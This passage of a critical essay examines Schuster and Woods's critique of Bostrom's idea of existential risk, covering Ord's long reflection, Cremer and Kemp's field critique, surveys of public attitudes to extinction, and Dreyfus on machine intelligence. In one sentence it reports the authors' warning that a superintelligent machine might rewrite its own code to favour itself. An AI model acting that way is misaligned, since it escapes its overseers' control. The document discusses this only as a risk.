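This is close to Jonas's duty to hand on the capacity for responsibility. Both arguments imply that we shouldn't decide for our descendants. They differ over power, since Bostrom wants future people to have a great deal of it and Schuster and Woods fear that some powers, once acquired, would permanently remove other options. We can't determine which danger is greater from uncertainty about value. That uncertainty is a reason to wait where waiting is safe, though not forever, because a society that stays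 human for another century can still change its mind, and remaking itself may be irreversible.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a safe level, then take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best, and only afterwards try to bring that future about. He calls the second stage the long reflection. The wiki entry *long reflection* collects suggested lengths, which range from centuries to perhaps a million years. Ord said in the interview that transforming humanity into something new might turn out to be even better than a flourishing human world, but that "we don't have to feel forced into that."

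Ord also distinguishes losing our potential from failing to use it. If humanity followed a poor path for millions of years but could have turned back at any time, he would call that a failure to achieve our potential, but not an existential catastrophe. Greaves similarly allows that one could regard settling other planets as an enormously good event without regarding it as a catastrophe if nobody ever does, since something that never happens isn't an event. So on Ord's view, people who could become posthuman but never do have suffered no existential catastrophe. The conclusion that remaining merely human is an existential failure fits Bostrom's 2002 paper much better than Ord's view.

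It is unclear whether the long reflection could happen. Koehler asked whether it would end up looking like ordinary politics, with all its tribalism. Ord agreed this was a real challenge and said present political debate falls far short of what he has in mind. He reached his plan by imagining humanity as a single coordinated agent and asking what it would do, which is the species-level thinking that Woods distrusts. Ord grants that we should often look instead at the differences between people. But those differences determine who gets to speak in the reflection and who can ignore its results, so the plan needs to account for them.

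### Choice, and the two sides of superintelligence

Transhumanists can also reply that they don't want to force enhancement on anyone. In a statement that Schuster and Woods quote, they ask that enhancement be widely available and that individuals have "broad discretion over which of these technologies to apply to themselves". This answers the suggestion that de-existentializing people would echo past political projects to destroy whole peoples, because those projects relied on force, while transhumanists would let people choose.

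Schuster and Woods respond that "widely available" doesn't mean consensual, free and universal, and that no new technology has reached everyone equally. The problem is worse with superintelligence because, as Bostrom himself points out, whoever builds it first might quickly dominate the world. Other people's right to decline would then give them very little protection.

The freedom to enhance oneself belongs to individuals, but Bostrom's definition judges the outcome for humanity as a whole. Suppose everyone in every generation freely turned enhancement down, and humanity eventually lost the ability to go further. A transhumanist who cares about individual choice should not object to any of those decisions, but under his definition they would together amount to an existential catastrophe. These judgments are consistent, since free choices can have bad results. But the fact that enhancement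 is voluntary then can't justify using a posthuman future as the measure of loss.

Schuster and Woods write that people might welcome "some kinds" of superintelligence, and that these might even expand the conditions for care.

Woods says on The Good Robot that superintelligence is both the goal and the problem. This is not a contradiction, and the remark is more useful as a point about risk, since a more valuable goal seems to justify more danger. In the invented example, a gamble with a one in 100,000 chance of the posthuman future, and extinction otherwise, has ten times the expected value of a guaranteed million years of human life. Bostrom advises making the attempt as safe as possible, and he could accept a long delay to do so. But humanity could not fulfil its potential as he understands it unless the delay eventually ended, and Schuster and Woods see no reason why the delay must end.

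## Reviews, related critiques and later debate, 2021 to 2026

Neither Bostrom nor Ord seems to have published a detailed reply to *Calamity Theory*. The literary scholar Bould (2023) reviewed it in *American Literary History*, under the title *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory*. He begins with dangers already present, such as rising carbon dioxide, depleted soil, and governments that spend far more on armies and borders than on averting climate change. By contrast, Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden disasters placed runaway global warming last.

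Another reviewer thought it fruitful to use existentialist philosophy to criticize Bostrom, but also ironic, because the two share the word "existential" only by coincidence. This limits how much Schuster and Woods can argue from the word. If Bostrom had called his subject "terminal risk", they could still object to technological maturity as a goal, but they could not complain that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means.

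### Criticism from inside the field

People who study existential risk have made similar objections. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the best world is the one with the most well-being) and strong longtermism (in some situations we ought to do whatever we expect to be best for the far future). Anyone who accepts all three will see the failure to reach a vast posthuman civilization as one of the worst things that could happen. Cremer and Kemp don't claim that every writer in the field accepts all three.

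Schuster and Woods argue that these values are mistaken, whereas Cremer and Kemp argue mainly that they are rare. In a survey Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In another survey, of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2007, 90% were male and the median age was in the early thirties. The second survey is fairly weak evidence about the public because it covers only people who had joined a transhumanist association, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many others would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

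Cremer and Kemp also concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry about the field's power. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, very rich donors fund much of it, and its ideas have reached the British government and the United Nations. They think it is risky to let one small group decide which dangers are worth accepting when people disagree about morality. The same objection would apply to Schuster and Woods if they had that influence, since most people's views are probably no closer to Heidegger's than to total utilitarianism.

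Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the field into four subjects. Extinction ethics would cover whether human extinction is bad, and why. Existential ethics would cover what makes one kind of society better than another, now or in the distant future. The other two, the study of catastrophic risks and the study of extinction risks, would cover causes and probabilities. A scientist could then estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without first deciding whether posthumans would be better than us.

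The split would also prevent a common confusion. Journalists often report Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Woods seems to do something similar on The Good Robot, where he mentions a one in six chance that AI will drive humans extinct within the century.

But some cases don't fit neatly on either side. A study of extinction would not cover a permanent global dictatorship, for example, and calling it a catastrophe takes a value judgement. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral views condemn, which would include the dictatorship. Their approach would not count a million years of contented human life as a catastrophe, and Schuster and Woods would agree with them on that.

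Woods might disagree with Cremer and Kemp about the human species. Cremer and Kemp want risk researchers to study *Homo sapiens* as it is, partly because living people can say what future they would like. This clearly answers Woods's question about what we are trying to protect, but Woods thinks the concept of the human is a problem. He also wants to widen the meaning of "existential", while Cremer and Kemp want to narrow the research.

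Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's long reflection on grounds that don't depend on a view of posthumans. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before working out its potential, but they argue that we can't know whether our potential is safe without some idea of what it is. They grant that this hardly matters for an asteroid, which would rule out almost every future anyone might want. It matters more for a permanent return to life without farming, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe but someone who cared more about freedom or equality than about industry might not.

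They credit Bostrom with being open about his values. Readers can see the transhumanism in his definition and reject it, whereas a writer who uses a word like "potential" can bring in the same values without anyone noticing, including the writer. Ord's neutral wording protects him from some of Schuster and Woods's criticism, but it also makes any such values harder to notice.

### How typical Bostrom's view still is

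In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide the history of existential risk studies up to 2020 into three waves. Bostrom's transhumanist work began the field. Effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, followed after 2009. Effective altruists mostly still wanted to maximise value but had no prior commitment to transhumanism. In 2015 Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt defined an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", with no mention of technological maturity.

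Some effective altruists went further and worried about futures worse than extinction, such as a technologically mature civilization that spreads across the universe and contains more suffering than happiness. Beard and Torres suggest that Bostrom would have to call this an acceptable outcome. That seems wrong, since his 2013 paper includes flawed realization among its classes of existential risk. But the example does show why technological maturity alone can't make an outcome acceptable.

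More recently, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have taken a different approach, studying what makes people vulnerable as well as the hazards they face. If a huge volcanic eruption blocks out sunlight and harvests fail, the deaths that follow are due partly to the eruption and partly to how heavily people depend on those harvests. Governments can reduce that dependence even if they can't prevent the eruption.

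Two ideas from this work come close to Woods's complaint about genocide. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, thinks human extinction would be bad because of the harm to the people who go through it, rather than because of the value that never comes to exist. On her view there is no great gulf between a disaster that kills everyone and one that kills very many. Adrian Currie, a philosopher, defines an existential risk simply as a threat to something's existence, so one always has to say what is under threat. By that definition a genocide is an existential risk to the people it targets. (Currie adds that researchers usually have in mind threats to the species or to crucial parts of civilization.)

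So someone who models crop failures today may not use the idea of technological maturity, and Schuster and Woods's criticism of it barely applies to that work. But Beard and Torres say that the waves overlap, that Bostrom's definitions remain popular, and that perhaps a large majority of the field's scholars are effective altruists with longtermist convictions. Cremer and Kemp go further and see no coherent alternative to the techno-utopian approach. Beard and Torres's account of the newer work seems closer to what researchers do, though Cremer and Kemp may be right about which texts most people read.

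Longtermists have also continued to debate how much the best futures could be worth. The Forethought paper *Beyond Existential Risk* shows that people within the field, as well as its critics, have doubts about unlimited value.

*The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković 2026) defends transhumanism against two other critics, the poet Adam Kirsch and the science writer Adam Becker. Ćirković is an astronomer who edited the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom. Kirsch thinks transhumanists aim for a world without us. Ćirković replies that new forms of life don't have to replace old ones, since bacteria survived the evolution of more complex cells, and birds and lizards have done well alongside mammals. He argues that posthumans could likewise share the world with ordinary humans.

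The same reply would also apply to a remark in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* about the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford. Schuster and Woods find its name ironic because "the future of humanity is not to be human anymore". Ćirković is right that this doesn't follow. But bacteria are a reassuring example, whereas the Neanderthals and the other human species that once lived alongside *Homo sapiens* are all extinct.

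Ćirković also defines transhumanism very broadly, as any thought or action based on the idea that the human condition isn't fixed and that knowledge can improve it. Schuster and Woods would nearly qualify as transhumanists under this definition, since they welcome technologies that help people live together and don't insist on keeping humans as they are. Someone could accept transhumanism in this sense and still deny that a future without technological maturity would be a catastrophe.

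Ćirković does better when he asks what would keep a society merely human. It might have to ban research on advanced AI, or the settlement of space, and it would still face terrorists with weapons that already exist. Schuster and Woods doubt that mass surveillance would stop every such group, and think it would create new existential risks. They hope for more collective decision-making, perhaps with some kind of planetary government, but admit that people have yet to invent it. Ćirković's question remains open, but transhumanists face it too, since they would have to control even more powerful technology.

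### What people think about extinction

Cremer and Kemp want the field to find out what the public values. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, had already tested Parfit's claim that most people underrate the difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Parfit's figure was 99%, but they used 80% so that recovery would be plausible. They then asked those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Choosing the second difference means finding extinction uniquely bad.

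Some participants read only the three outcomes. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. Another group read that survivors would recover and that humanity would go on to have a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Sample | Outcomes only | With reminder of the long future | With promised utopia |
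| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855 people) | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196 people) | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71 people) | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

(The sample sizes for the British and US public include people in two other versions of the experiment. When the victims were zebras, 44% of the British and 35% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the figures were 47% and 29%, though the American result was not clearly different from the 19% who found extinction uniquely bad with no prompt.)

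Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to forget about the long term unless reminded. The numbers fit this conclusion, which counts against the idea that only a few philosophers care about the distant future. However, participants given the utopia version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which the other versions didn't mention. Some of the increase may come from that sentence rather than from the promise of utopia.

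More importantly for Schuster and Woods, nobody in the promised utopia has to be posthuman. Its people are much happier than we are and live in peace for a very long time, but they have no enhanced minds or settlements in space. Someone could find the loss of that future terrible without having any interest in technological maturity.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report newer surveys, from 2022 to 2024, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two thirds of the Americans they asked, and 70% of a sample of 143 people in China, said extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans rated most highly included the loss of all human progress and a failure of our duty to protect future generations. That duty sounds more like Jonas than Bostrom. The concern about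 lost progress is one reason to suspect that the sentence about knowledge and culture affected the earlier experiment.

How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends a lot on how the question is asked. In one American sample, 63% agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another sample ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

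Coleman and colleagues then gave some of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the kind of reasoning Bostrom applies to future lives. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, but made no difference to how highly they prioritised preventing it. They may have rejected the reasoning, already used something like it, or not seen how to apply it to extinction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it isn't evidence that the public has considered and rejected Bostrom's argument.

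None of these surveys included a question about the case that divides Bostrom from his critics, a long and contented human future that never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it odd to put that future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They are probably right, but a survey could easily test this.

### Dreyfus and the abilities of machines

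AI has changed a great deal since 2021, which affects one argument in the book. Schuster and Woods cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger to argue that computers would never reach general intelligence without a sense of being in a world. Dreyfus thought people understand a situation partly because they live in it and have a feel for what could happen next.

AI systems in late 2026 prove famous conjectures in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A defender of Dreyfus could argue that these systems have no world of their own and only draw on ours through text people have written. That may be true, but if so, a machine can do a great deal of general intellectual work without a lived world. Bostrom's worries about superintelligence depend on what machines can do, whether or not anything matters to them.

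Schuster and Woods also mention scientists who think computation can never cross certain limits of complexity. Even if such limits exist, they could lie far above human abilities.

The book would lose little by dropping Dreyfus's argument, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. There, Schuster and Woods warn that a superintelligent machine might rewrite its own code to favour itself, or that whoever built it might dominate everyone else. Both warnings assume that such a machine is possible. Their points about unequal access, and about companies that don't answer to the public, become more pressing as machines improve. People would still disagree about which values to give a machine, and a very capable machine would not by itself make a posthuman future desirable.

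Their argument about finitude and care doesn't need Dreyfus either, though their comparison with unbeatable chess programs is weaker than it looks. Programs have been better than any human for many years, and people can still enjoy playing each other because they agree not to use the programs. That agreement would be much harder to reach about work or war, where those who kept using the machines would have an advantage.

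### Woods's work since the book

Woods has continued to work mainly on scale and the environment. On 12 May 2025 he gave a lecture at ICI Berlin, "Scale Critique and the Subject of Technoscience", with climate modelling as its central example. A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates what happens in each box at each time step. The size of the boxes and the length of the steps set the model's resolution. Clouds can be much smaller than a box, so modellers have to approximate their effects with a formula.

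Using the philosophy of Gilbert Simondon, Woods argues that moving between scales as different as weather and climate helps form the scientist as a thinking subject. He also criticises writers on scale for taking that subject for granted when they contrast "the human scale" with everything too large or too small to perceive. This criticism seems to apply to his own 2014 essay, in which he questioned whether one could scale up the concept of the human but said much less about the everyday human he started from.

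At the time of the lecture, Woods was finishing *Trophic Time: A Media Theory of the Ecosystem*, a book about the concepts of the ecosystem and the earth system. He was also studying the cultural politics of symbiosis and Marxist criticisms of green technology and carbon markets.
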